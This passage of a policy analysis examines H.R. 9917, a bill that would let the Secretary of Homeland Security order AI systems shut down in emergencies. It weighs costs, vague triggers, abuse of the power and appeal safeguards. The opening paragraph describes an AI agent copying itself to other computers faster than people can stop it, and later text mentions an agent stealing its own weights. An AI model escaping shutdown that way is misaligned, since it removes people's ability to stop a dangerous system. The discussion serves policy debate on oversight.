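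Their argument depends on the agent staying where it is. If it can copy itself to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. A power cut would therefore help only in the fairly narrow case where the agent is dangerous enough to justify the disruption, the authorities know where it is, and it cannot move quickly.

Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it. The criticism is only partly fair to H.R. 9917, which requires companies to build the controls and the department to check that companies obeyed an order. It is much stronger in cases like theirs, where the dangerous copy runs outside the company's control.

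### Whether governments should have this power

The best argument for a legal shutdown power is that governments will act in an emergency anyway. In June, the US government used an export control directive against Anthropic's models. Lieu calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument" and writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." A law made in advance can require proportionate action, a report to Congress and a chance to appeal, so it may restrain officials as much as it empowers them.

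A company also has less incentive than the public to shut down its system. Suppose a shutdown would cost the company $30 million a day, while leaving the system on creates a 5 per cent chance of a $2 billion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million, so shutting down is better for society. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $10 million and it saves money by waiting. Fines and lawsuits can reduce this difference, but they usually come after the disaster.

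Supporters add that reliable controls could help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares them to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is weak evidence of support for this bill, because someone can want companies to have a kill switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

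Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it would be justified. The first objection is the weakest against H.R. 9917, because the bill names the Secretary. The other two are stronger, because "loss of control" could describe anything from a disobedient email assistant to an agent that has stolen its own weights, and turning off "the system" could mean turning off one customer's agent or a model that millions of people use.

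The same problem affects other proposals. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on November 19, would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that this phrase and California's "emergency" both require judgement and can't simply be measured.

Precise triggers would not entirely solve this, because nobody can list every way an AI system might fail. A sensible compromise would be to require stronger evidence for more severe measures. A vague warning sign could justify suspending one account or slowing the system for a day. A full shutdown would require either serious harm or proof that milder measures had failed.

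Officials could abuse the power to punish a company that had criticised them or to help its competitors. Under H.R. 9917, the order takes effect before any court reviews it, and the first appeal goes to the same Secretary who issued it. Information that companies submit in confidence is exempt from freedom of information laws, so journalists would struggle to check whether the incident behind an order was real.

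The bill's supporters can point to the report to Congress and to review by the appeals court, but these protections may come too late for a company that loses its customers in the first week. An automatic expiry would help more. If an order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, the government could still act within minutes but would soon have to show its evidence to someone independent. The judge would need technical advice, and would sometimes let a dangerous system back on. That risk seems acceptable if the government can issue a new order as soon as it has new evidence.

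**Disruption of services that depend on the model.** H.R. 9917 directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rule, but the emergency order has to be proportionate only to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown would cause. An official could therefore comply with the text while shutting down a model that hundreds of hospitals rely on, even if a narrower measure would have worked.

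Adding that requirement would be easy, but it would also give officials a reason to hesitate. Suppose a shutdown would cause $50 million of disruption a day, and a real incident would cause $1 billion of damage a day if nobody stopped it. If these are the only costs, shutting down is worthwhile when the chance that the incident is real is above 5 per cent:

$50 million ÷ $1 billion = 5 per cent

If the services that depend on the model have tested fallbacks, the disruption might fall to $10 million a day. The official could then justify a shutdown on a 1 per cent chance and act before the evidence was clear. A false alarm would also cost $40 million a day less.
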